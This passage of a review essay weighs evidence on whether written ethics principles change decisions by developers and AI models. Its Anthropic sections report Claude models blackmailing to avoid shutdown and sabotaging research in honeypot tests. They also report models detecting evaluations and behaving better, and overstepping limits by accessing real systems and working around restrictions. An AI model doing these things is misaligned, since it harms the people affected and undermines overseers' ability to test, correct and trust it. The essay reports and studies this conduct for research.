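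The hazards were familiar, such as unequal error rates, leaks of personal data and explanations that users cannot understand. The measures covered only two harms to society as a whole, poor understanding of AI systems and environmental damage, and none covered political or economic harm. More than half of the measures examined the model itself, and few looked at how its parts and users interact. Only 27 per cent came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. For example, one measure counts how often a model completes sentences with offensive content. A lower score means the model does this less often, but it does not show that fewer people were hurt.

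This evidence is weaker for AI agents than for older systems. The main search covered papers published up to August 2023, before agents were in wide use, and left out measures that companies don't make public. It may also have missed some safety work, since engineers who test a system's reliability don't necessarily call this ethics.

The OECD's public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI supports that suspicion. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examined the 938 tools listed there on 17 July 2025. Transparency was the most common objective, followed by robustness and fairness. Few tools addressed explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Most were software or procedures such as checklists, and training materials were the rarest.

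The catalogue also contained 24 trust marks, schemes that certify an AI system or its maker against set criteria. Most dealt with testing a finished system or monitoring it in use, and far fewer with design or data collection. Such a scheme may catch a biased hiring program before release, but by then the company has already paid to build it and has a reason to argue that it should be certified.

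Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's labels without recoding the entries. The apparent shortage of explainability tools may therefore partly reflect labelling, since a program that explains a model's decisions could reasonably count as a transparency tool instead. The totals also don't show how many organisations use the tools.

### What developers write

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* examines how OpenAI, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models), describes its own work. It covers 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, plus 30 research publications that used some form of the word "ethics". It counts key terms by year and examines the passages in which "ethics" appears.

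Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8 per cent) used the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. In 2024, OpenAI's articles mentioned "ethics" 7 times, "risk" 386 times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. "Ethics" was more common in the research literature, appearing in 31 of the 180 publications reviewed.

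The paper claims there is significant ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to improve a company's reputation without changing its conduct. Its word counts are poor evidence for this, because a company doing so would presumably use the word "ethics" more often, and an article can discuss discrimination or child safety at length without it. Word counts can also mislead when a term has two meanings. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a term from reinforcement learning (a way of training programs by reward), where it means a program's method of choosing actions. The researchers noticed this by checking the surrounding phrases.

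The study shows that safety and risk became the main terms of OpenAI's public language. These terms suit dangerous capabilities better than questions of justice. The change in language does not show whether the company's decisions changed in the same direction.

*Ethics by Configuration* covers 40,079 files of instructions that developers give to coding agents, taken from 8,893 public software projects. The models flagged 39.4 per cent of the files as containing at least one ethics-related statement. About 85 per cent of the flagged files were truly relevant, and the models found about 89 per cent of all relevant files, so the true share is probably around 38 per cent (39.4 × 0.85 / 0.89).

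Accountability appeared in 20.6 per cent of files, transparency in 16.0, privacy and security in 15.1, and reliability and safety in 14.4. Fairness appeared in only 5.6 per cent, and human, social and environmental wellbeing in 0.6. The researchers then read 702 samples closely. Of these, 57 per cent named developers, project maintainers or other members of the project's community, while only 20 per cent named the software's end users or society.

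The narrow focus is partly what one would expect. The files exist to organise work on a project, and an instruction to keep passwords out of published code protects the public without mentioning it. Some of the details are more worrying:

- Of 95 files on accountability, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, but only 15 asked anyone to review what it had produced.
- None of the 93 files on fairness dealt with discrimination or bias. Most concerned translation or access for people with disabilities.
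- Of the 15 files that dealt with crediting AI for its contributions, 6 told the agent to leave out any sign of its involvement.

The researchers matched statements to principles by content, so many of the statements may reflect ordinary engineering habits that their writers never thought of as ethics. The researchers did not test whether agents obey the instructions.

### The OECD and UNESCO texts compared with the 24 risks

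The OECD's principles, in their amended form of 2024, deal with the 24 risks on MIT's list very unevenly.

| Treatment in the OECD text | Risks |
|---|---|
| Named outright (10) | Discrimination; loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities; false information; disinformation and influence; loss of human agency; inequality and worse jobs; environmental harm; lack of robustness; lack of transparency |
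| Reached only by stretching a general principle (10) | Toxic content; unequal performance across groups; loss of a shared sense of reality; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and scams; overreliance; devaluation of human effort; AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; multi-agent risks |
| Beyond what any single organisation could address (3) | Competitive dynamics; concentration of power; governance failure |
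| Not addressed (1) | AI welfare and rights |

Some placements are debatable. For example, the OECD calls for protecting natural environments but does not mention AI's electricity use. A second coder might also count unequal performance as a named risk, because the text refers to harmful bias.

Discrimination and privacy are the risks the texts cover most clearly. The OECD asks everyone who builds or operates AI to respect non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and UNESCO gives each subject its own principle. UNESCO is more specific about some other risks. The preamble to UNESCO (2021) names hate speech, a form of toxic content. The recommendation is voluntary, but it explicitly bans social scoring and mass surveillance, as Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* highlights.

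Dangerous capabilities are harder to find in the texts. The closest OECD wording is that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". A conscientious developer could take this as a duty to test whether a model can help someone design a biological weapon, while another could test only for crashes and data leaks. The text does not specify which abilities to test for or what result should prevent a release.

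The OECD gives more guidance on agents that act unsupervised. Its definition of an AI system allows for different levels of autonomy, and the OECD asks for human oversight and a way to override a system that misbehaves. But it does not specify which actions need a person's approval beforehand, and an override is of little use if an agent has already deleted files. It also does not specifically address cases where several agents each behave acceptably but cause harm together.

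Competitive dynamics and concentration of power are difficult for a different reason. Even a company that fully accepted a principle against racing could not stop its rivals from racing, as the example of the two companies showed. The OECD mostly treats competition as desirable, asking governments to encourage "innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". Competition could improve safety where customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, but it would not remedy a race in which they can't. On power, the OECD asks governments to ensure that the benefits of AI are broadly and fairly shared, and UNESCO asks them to prevent the abuse of dominant market positions. Both are right to address governments, since only governments could enforce such limits on every company. An agreement not to race would fit most obviously in the OECD's section on international co-operation, but that section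 concentrates on shared knowledge, technical standards and indicators.

These gaps matter because they include risks that experts rate among the most severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings that MIT collected from experts. The experts expected five risks to cause the most severe harm by 2030 without further safeguards: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The OECD explicitly names only false information.

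Other kinds of document have similar gaps, so the format of ethics principles is probably not the only cause. *Unmitigated* reports on public documents from 200 large companies, including the 100 largest in the world by market value. Of those 100, 41 acknowledged discrimination as a risk of AI and 26 acknowledged loss of privacy, but only 4 mentioned dangerous capabilities. None mentioned competitive dynamics or concentration of power, perhaps because companies have little reason to list their own market power as a danger. Weapons and cyberattacks were an exception, with 35 companies acknowledging them. Hung and colleagues found that few of the US federal documents they examined discussed multi-agent risks, and that most documents that mentioned a given risk gave it no more than a few sentences.

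The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies and found that companies' own voluntary policies best covered the risks from the most advanced systems. The scores are one person's, but they suggest that companies can write about these risks when they choose to.

### Whether general wording can stretch to new risks

Defenders of broad principles can reply that the principles are meant to cover new kinds of systems. The OECD says it wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time". A detailed list of dangers drawn up in 2019 would have become outdated, but a requirement that AI be safe throughout its life applies to both an agent and a program that sorts photographs.

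The texts partly support this. The Australian government published its principles in 2019, years before coding agents were in common use, yet their headings fit the new technology quite well. *Ethics by Configuration* matched the principles to concrete instructions to agents. For example, it found instructions to ask a person before publishing a change, which fit under accountability, and instructions not to describe untested work as working, which fit under transparency.

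But in the same files, the principle of fairness moved away from its central meaning. It came to cover translated menus and screen readers, and no longer covered discrimination. Those features are worth having, but a project could truthfully report that its instructions address fairness without having considered bias at all.

The OECD's revisions also suggest that flexible wording has limits. In 2023 the OECD amended its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the principles apply to systems that generate content. In 2024 it added text on misinformation and on uses outside a system's intended purpose, as well as the provision on overriding a system. There would have been little need for these changes if the general wording of 2019 had been enough. The next full review is due by 2029, which is a long wait for guidance on systems whose abilities change within months.

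Stretching a framework's wording works best when someone with authority does it and publishes the result. A regulator or standards body could interpret "unreasonable safety risks" as requiring tests for specified dangerous capabilities, and every developer would then know what to do. If each developer interprets the phrase alone, the one under the most commercial pressure has the most to gain from a narrow reading.

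## Experiments on whether written principles change decisions

Even a precisely worded principle has no effect unless it changes what people or machines decide. Experiments can test this directly. Those on people are most reliable when researchers randomly choose who sees the text, because the groups are then alike on average and a large enough difference in their decisions probably comes from the text.

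### The test of the ACM code

The best-known experiment on software developers tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 undergraduates and 105 professional developers how they would act in 11 short invented situations (vignettes). The professionals all worked in the United States and had at least five years of experience.

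Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told 29 of the students and 49 of the professionals that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The other 34 students and 56 professionals read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Most vignettes came from questions that developers had posted on an online forum, on topics such as collecting users' data or being honest with a customer. One resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen cars ran software that cut their emissions only when it detected an official test. For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

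The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any vignette, among either students or professionals. They also tracked whether the students looked at the code, and leaving out two who barely looked at it did not change the result. The answers to the Dieselgate vignette show how little the code seemed to matter.

| Would write the test-evading software | Saw the code | Did not see the code |
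|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |

Two in five professionals were willing to write the software, which is alarming in itself. But the groups were too small to settle whether the code had an effect. The usual margin of error for a difference between two shares is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where *p* is the share in each group and *n* its size. For the professionals this comes to about 19 percentage points. The observed difference was 5 points in the wrong direction, so the true effect of the code could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of 13 points and a rise of 24. The result is hard to square with a code that halves the number of developers willing to cheat, since that would be a fall of 19 points. It is compatible with a code that dissuades one in three of them, which many companies would consider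 well worth the cost of a web page.

The researchers would have needed about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 30 per cent. They could also have reduced some of the noise without recruiting more people by giving each participant a total score across the vignettes. Instead they tested each vignette separately and corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction was reasonable. On one vignette about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50 per cent of those who didn't. That gap would be significant if it were the only comparison, but with 11 comparisons, at least one gap that unlikely would turn up by chance more than a fifth of the time.

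Members of the comparison group had also read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether the ACM's text adds anything to a general reminder, but not whether such reminders work.

Vignettes have other weaknesses, some of which McNamara and colleagues point out. Real situations rarely offer exactly two options, and people may not do what they say they would. Nobody in the experiment had a manager waiting for the software or a job to lose. The study therefore tests whether people apply a code when they risk nothing by doing so, and provides little evidence about whether they follow it when they could suffer for it. One vignette also left little room for improvement, because 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at the office rather than take work data home on a personal drive.

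The most suggestive result came from asking participants afterwards whether the vignettes had reminded them of any news stories. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have written the cheating software. Of the 44 who did not mention it, 12 would have (p = 0.013, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap). McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers how similar decisions turned out may work better than a code. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal. Those who follow such news may care more about ethics, or may have recognised which answer looked bad. An inexpensive trial could settle this by giving the news story to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

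Other writers have drawn stronger conclusions from the experiment than it supports. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) cites it to argue that ethical guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the experimenters, was more careful, saying in NC State's *Code of Ethics Doesn’t Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018) that the team had been "unable to find any effect". Earlier research was also more favourable to codes than the null result suggests. McNamara and colleagues adapted their design from a 1998 experiment on business students that also found no significant effect, but they list six studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present.

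### A method that students had to use

A code sets out what developers should value, but they must still raise those values at the right moment. An alternative is to require ethical discussion as part of the work. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, tried this with RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics in which people start with the facts of a problem, consider the possible solutions and the values at stake, and reach a decision they can defend. The method does not prescribe any values.

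The participants were undergraduates at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, in five groups of four or five. Over a ten-week course, each group designed a prototype of a futuristic product. The teachers made RESOLVEDD one of the design requirements, gave two lectures on it and held regular sessions to answer questions. At the final event, each group had to present a poster explaining the ethical issues it had found and what it had done about them. The researchers interviewed the groups after the course and concluded that the method had led the students to consider ethics and show more responsibility, even though they had used it only because they had to.

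This is encouraging, since most developers in a company would also use such a method because somebody told them to. But it is weak evidence of an effect. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the students would have discussed ethics on a course without RESOLVEDD. They also had weekly workshops and teachers who evidently wanted to hear about ethics, which few commercial projects can offer. The products were not meant to be feasible yet, so the study could not show whether the discussions made anything safer. Vakkuri and Kemell note two criticisms from an earlier study of the method in biology teaching, that it was time-consuming and that it gave users no feedback on whether they had succeeded.

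### Company codes and honesty pledges

Business researchers have studied codes of conduct for much longer than anyone has studied AI principles, and their results conflict. In 2001, Adams, Tashchian and Shore surveyed 766 working Americans and found that codes were associated with fewer violations. In 2002, Farrell, Cobbin and Farrell surveyed 545 employees and 25 managers at eight companies and found the codes ineffective. Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed such studies in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008) and attributed the conflict to inconsistent definitions, poor data and methods, and a lack of theory. For example, if one researcher counts a code as effective when employees have heard of it and another when theft declines, they can reach different findings and both be right.

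A decade later, the evidence was not much clearer. Babri, Davidson and Helin (2019), in *An Updated Inquiry into the Study of Corporate Codes of Ethics*, reviewed 100 empirical papers from 2005 to 2016. They found that people generally viewed codes favourably, but that codes could have good and bad outcomes and were not enough by themselves to protect workers' rights. Much of the codes' content still protected the company more than anyone else. *The Ethics of Codes of Ethics*, a thesis from the Australian National University, adds that many of the original studies are of poor quality, so combining more of them would not necessarily give a more reliable answer.

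A more useful approach is to ask what distinguishes the codes that work. Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, examined how unethical behaviour at work varied with five features of a code besides its existence:

- what it contains
- how often the company communicates about it
- how good that communication is
- whether senior managers embed it in the organisation
- whether local managers do

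Together with the existence of a code, these features explained 32 per cent of the variation in the unethical behaviour that people had observed, which does not mean that they reduced misconduct by 32 per cent. The existence of a code by itself explained very little, and some codes were counterproductive. The result fits the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites, in which codes mattered only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. But it is a correlation, and managers who take a code seriously probably also hire more carefully and punish theft more reliably, so they might have an honest workplace without the code.

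Trials of honesty pledges avoid this problem because researchers can randomly assign who makes the pledge. They also show the risk of relying on a single study. In 2012, Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020, the same researchers and two others reported that they could not reproduce the effect, even with more than a thousand participants. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs that somebody had fabricated data in one of its experiments.

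A much larger trial found that pledges can work. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) had 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States play a game in which they earned money, declared it for tax and could keep more by lying. The researchers compared 21 oaths with no oath. Ten oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The other 11 made no clear difference, and neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which would work best.

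These effects are too small for the ACM experiment to have detected reliably. Unlike the vignettes, the game measured what people did when honesty cost them money. But the sums were small and the temptation came soon after the oath, whereas a developer may face a deadline months after signing a code. Still, the trial shows that a short text can change behaviour a little, and that its wording is worth testing before anyone adopts it.

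### How a constitution enters an AI model's training

A company can also write principles for an AI model to apply. Instruction files guide coding agents as they work, whereas a constitution shapes a model during training. *Claude's Constitution*, published by the frontier developer Anthropic, describes the values and behaviour the company intends its Claude models to have. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that the models' behaviour may not always match it.

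Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe Anthropic's methods in some detail. The main stages are as follows.

1. Pretraining. A model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Along the way it learns how AI systems tend to behave in stories, including science fiction in which they behave badly.
2. Training on synthetic documents. Another language model writes documents that discuss the constitution and stories about AI systems that act in accordance with it. The pretrained model learns from these as it did from ordinary text, by predicting the words.
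3. Training on example conversations. Engineers collect examples of good answers and train the model to produce similar ones. The constitution can guide both the questions and the answers.
4. Reinforcement learning. The model responds to many tasks, an automated process scores its responses, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

For one set of example conversations, the researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude write a hard question related to each. In a typical question, a user had a reasonable goal but could achieve it by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude drafted an answer under instructions to follow the constitution, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and revised the answer to fit that section better. The researchers used only the finished conversation for training and left out the instructions.

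The documents in the second stage taught the constitution's content better than conversations containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because models get most of their knowledge from documents, while conversations mainly teach them how to use it. A second Anthropic study from the same month, *Model Spec Midtraining* (summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*), also found that teaching a model the content of its written specification improved what it learned from later training.

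### Which training reduced misconduct

Kutasov and colleagues measured misconduct mainly with honeypots, tests that give a model an opportunity to do something wrong. In the best-known one, the model handles email for a fictional organisation. It learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. Two others let the model sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Averaged over the three, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs before any extra training. The table shows the effects of different additions to the training. A token is a word or part of a word.

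| Extra training | Misconduct in the honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar honeypots (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite against the constitution | 19% |

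In the second row, misconduct fell by less than a third, which is surprising because every example showed an AI declining an opportunity very similar to those in the test. In many of these examples, the AI ignored the opportunity and continued its task. A model that imitates them can learn to keep working without learning why blackmail would be wrong. Examples that included the reasons for declining worked much better.

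Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of honeypot examples, and it used about a twenty-eighth of the text. In these conversations the user has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, so they look nothing like a test in which the AI reads email and takes actions. After this training, the model went through its options in its written reasoning in the blackmail test. It rejected the threat as a violation of Kyle's privacy, then accepted that the organisation was entitled to shut it down.

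The documents and stories helped as well. In a separate experiment, a large set of them cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement persisted after reinforcement learning. (The 65 per cent is for blackmail alone, so it should not be compared with the 22 per cent average in the table.)

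It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the constitution's particular principles. The last two rows of the table seem to show that almost all the benefit of the advice came from rewriting the answers with the constitution in view. But the rewrite also gave Claude a second attempt at each answer, which might have helped even without a constitution. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having Claude rewrite one set of answers using the constitution and another using only a general request to be thoughtful. Kutasov and colleagues have a similar doubt about the stories. They wrote many of them to portray an AI with good psychological health, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

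Despite these doubts, the evidence that written principles can change behaviour is stronger in the experiments on models than in those on people. The effects are large, and the researchers could vary one part of the training at a time. But they could also repeat a text thousands of times and adjust the model until its behaviour changed. No employer can do this with a developer, so the success of a constitution is poor evidence that a code of ethics will change how staff behave.

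### Why training on similar cases carried over poorly

Training on honeypots can reduce misconduct on honeypots to nearly zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it did not reduce misconduct on a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of behaviour. Training on the small set of advice conversations gave the best overall result on that audit. Released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training.

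The researchers think that safety training leaves gaps, where the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, without tasks in which the model uses other software. In their view, when the model was running an organisation's email, it continued the situation the way a dramatic story often goes. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test of research sabotage when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on honeypots fills one gap and leaves the others open. It also spoils the honeypots as a measure of how the model behaves in other situations, because the model has already been trained on them.

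Advice and stories may do better because they change the model's predictions about how AIs behave in general. That is still a hypothesis, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. They tested the methods mostly on small and medium-sized models and do not claim that these would stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

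Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less hopeful assessment seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but it comes from people who investigate the failures of the company's own models. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to some very different tests, though their own first attempt did not. Lindsey's assessment suggests that such failures remain common. A constitution is therefore better treated as a promising method whose results need checking in each new setting than as a safeguard that works everywhere.

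### From conduct on tests to harm in use

A honeypot shows that a model can misbehave in a given situation, and comparing two versions of the model shows whether training made this less likely there. Neither measures how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The blackmail scenario was not designed to be typical. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said it was meant to produce results vivid enough to make the risk real to policymakers.

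A good score can also overstate a model's safety if the model recognises the test and behaves better as a result. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it had realised that they were tests. Anthropic had trained the model on synthetic honeypots, and this training may have made honeypots easier to spot. The personal blog monkfrom.earth, summarising an Anthropic paper of May 2026, reports that Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26 per cent of the problems in one coding benchmark but in under 1 per cent of real conversations, and that its written reasoning rarely revealed this.

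A model that does nothing wrong in 1,000 independent test runs could still have a true misconduct rate as high as 0.3 per cent, since a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 runs about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). If the model were widely used, that rate would produce about 3,000 cases of misconduct in every million similar tasks. This estimate assumes that the tasks resemble the tests, which is in doubt.

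Incidents in 2026 show how models can fail in settings their designers did not anticipate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, with internet access deliberately switched on, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these actions affected real people and organisations. By then Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in its production models for months.

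But these incidents do not give a rate for ordinary use either, because the testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models and had given the models hacking tasks. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, it found no other case as severe as the first four. This is only partly reassuring, since most of the transcripts probably offered no opportunity for such harm and the search relied partly on Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes less serious misconduct outside formal tests, including cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a paywall or access token. The company judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

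None of these reports compares the model with an otherwise identical one trained without a constitution, so they cannot show whether the written principles prevented other incidents. A developer could find out by giving both versions the same kinds of real work, under close monitoring, and counting the harmful actions per million tasks. The trial would have to be limited to work where mistakes are easy to reverse, so it could not measure the harms that matter most.

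## Surveys and interviews with people who build AI

Experiments can test whether a principle changes a decision, but they reveal much less about what happens to it in an ordinary working week, when a product is due and the people involved want different things. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking staff.

### What staff can and cannot tell researchers

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, dating from 2019 to August 2025. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews can reveal the order of events and people's reasons, such as why a team released its product despite having found a bias. Surveys are worse at this but show how common an answer is among those who reply.

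People can describe themselves differently depending on how they are asked. In *Operationalising AI ethics*, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) studied practitioners' motives at Oxford through 54 survey responses and six interviews. The survey respondents said they felt fairly comfortable raising ethical concerns about a product, while the interviewees said the opposite. Both groups may have been right about their own workplaces, but the survey alone would have given a reassuring picture.

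Employers also affect who takes part. Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for the Stanford-led study *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and interviewed 25, most of them responsible for AI ethics at technology companies. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded.

A low response rate is especially damaging to a survey because the survey's result is a percentage. If one in six of the people invited replies, and 60 per cent of those say that their company takes ethics seriously, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 10 to 93 per cent. The direction of the bias is hard to know. People with a grievance may be keener to talk, but those with the most damaging stories may have the most to lose by telling them.

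Researchers have also studied some groups much more than others. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia, and most dealt with older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues call for studies inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, since nobody knows how well findings from other companies apply to them.

### Who knows the principles and who uses them

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Two-thirds came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest from online forums and social media. The team discarded 25 forum responses that duplicated other people's answers and 24 responses, from both sources, that a language model seemed to have written.

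Of the 414 respondents, 307 had professional experience of developing AI. Among these, 92 per cent were at least somewhat familiar with privacy as a principle of AI ethics, 89 per cent with transparency and 88 per cent with accountability. Democracy and the rule of law was the least familiar principle, at 76 per cent. Respondents without such experience were less familiar with the principles, at 81 per cent for privacy and 58 per cent for democracy and the rule of law. In the experienced group, 24 per cent said they always considered ethics principles in their work, 45 per cent said they often did, and 12 per cent said they rarely or never did.

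These figures probably overstate what respondents know and do, because nobody tested their knowledge and "considering" a principle can mean anything from a passing thought to a redesign. When developers described their companies' ethical risk assessments, one mentioned security checks before release and another wrote only "Peer reviews". One AI researcher admitted to lying in the ethics statements for scientific papers by repeating the same two sentences, which said there was no risk.

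People also seem to rate their own knowledge more highly than other people's. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries, and 82 per cent agreed that a lack of ethical knowledge was an obstacle. It was the most widely accepted item on a list the researchers had prepared.

Baldwin and colleagues also compared how often people in different roles considered the principles.

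| Role | People with AI development experience | Considered some ethics principles at least occasionally |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance and maintenance | 20 | 92.3% |
| Security and privacy | 13 | 91.7% |
| Management | 62 | 91.5% |
| Research and ethics | 25 | 90.0% |
| Software development and data science | 142 | 85.4% |
| Requirements analysis | 39 | 75.0% |

The top two rows are misleading. Staff in quality assurance and security gave most principles less attention than their colleagues did, with privacy as the main exception. A security engineer who encrypts databases every day can truthfully say they often think about ethics. These groups are also very small, so if one security specialist changed their answer, the security figure would move by about 8 percentage points.

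The bottom row is more worrying, because requirements analysts turn what a client wants into the specification that engineers build from. Of the 34 analysts who answered a more detailed question, 8 rarely or never included ethics in their requirements documents. Ten thought ethics requirements hindered a project, though 20 thought they improved it.

Differences between roles accounted for only 2.9 per cent of the variation in how familiar people were with the principles, but 15.5 per cent of the variation in how often they considered them. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that the norms of a role or organisation influence behaviour more than knowledge does. This conclusion is too strong, because most of the variation in both measures was between people in the same role. Each extra point on the five-point familiarity scale was also associated with about 0.3 points more on the five-point frequency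 scale. This could be because knowing the principles leads people to consider them, but it could also be because people who often deal with ethics at work learn the principles, or because some respondents choose high numbers whatever the question.

Regional differences were mostly modest. Europeans reported the least familiarity with every principle except privacy, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. North Americans knew more about laws and official guidance on AI, apart from the EU's AI Act, and this difference remained significant after correction. Managers in North America were the most likely to report that their company had an ethics committee (57 per cent), while those in Europe more often reported ethics guidelines (64 per cent).

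Awareness has probably grown since the first frameworks appeared. Deng and colleagues report that in studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, whereas later participants usually did. The best evidence comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, so a change in who took part cannot explain the broad shift they reported towards taking AI ethics seriously. But in more than 120 of the 161 papers they reviewed, Deng and colleagues still found reports that companies gave such work a lower priority than other AI development. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, so hostility to the industry is unlikely to explain this finding.

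### What happens to fairness in a product team

None of these studies tracked an ethical principle through the whole development of a product, but their participants describe the stages in enough detail to infer what often happens to the principle of fairness.

An ethics specialist is usually the first to raise an ethical concern. Ali and colleagues call these specialists "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to win support for their work one coworker at a time. Engineers and product managers tend to respond warmly at this stage, when agreeing requires nothing of them, and one interviewee described them as happy to help.

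The team then has to check whether its system treats groups differently, which takes time, suitable data and some skill. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, although other details in the data can still reveal it. Others ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant. Such measures can conflict, as the hiring software showed, so someone who runs them all can probably find one that makes the product look fair.

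If the check finds a problem, fixing it may conflict with the product manager's targets for launch date and revenue. Companies also reward teams for measures such as user engagement, according to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief by Ali and colleagues on the Stanford interviews. An ethics specialist whose advice might lower one of these numbers needs irrefutable figures to support it, yet few companies collect the data needed to measure fairness. One interviewee said that however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way."

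Senior leaders can delay a release, and product managers decide how much time and money the ethics work gets, but ethics specialists can usually only advise. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, teams often consult these specialists too close to the launch, when changes are most expensive. The specialists' best chance is to get involved early or to present the problem as something other than ethics. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), based on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics in the American technology industry, found that they could get changes made by presenting them as matters of legal compliance or product quality.

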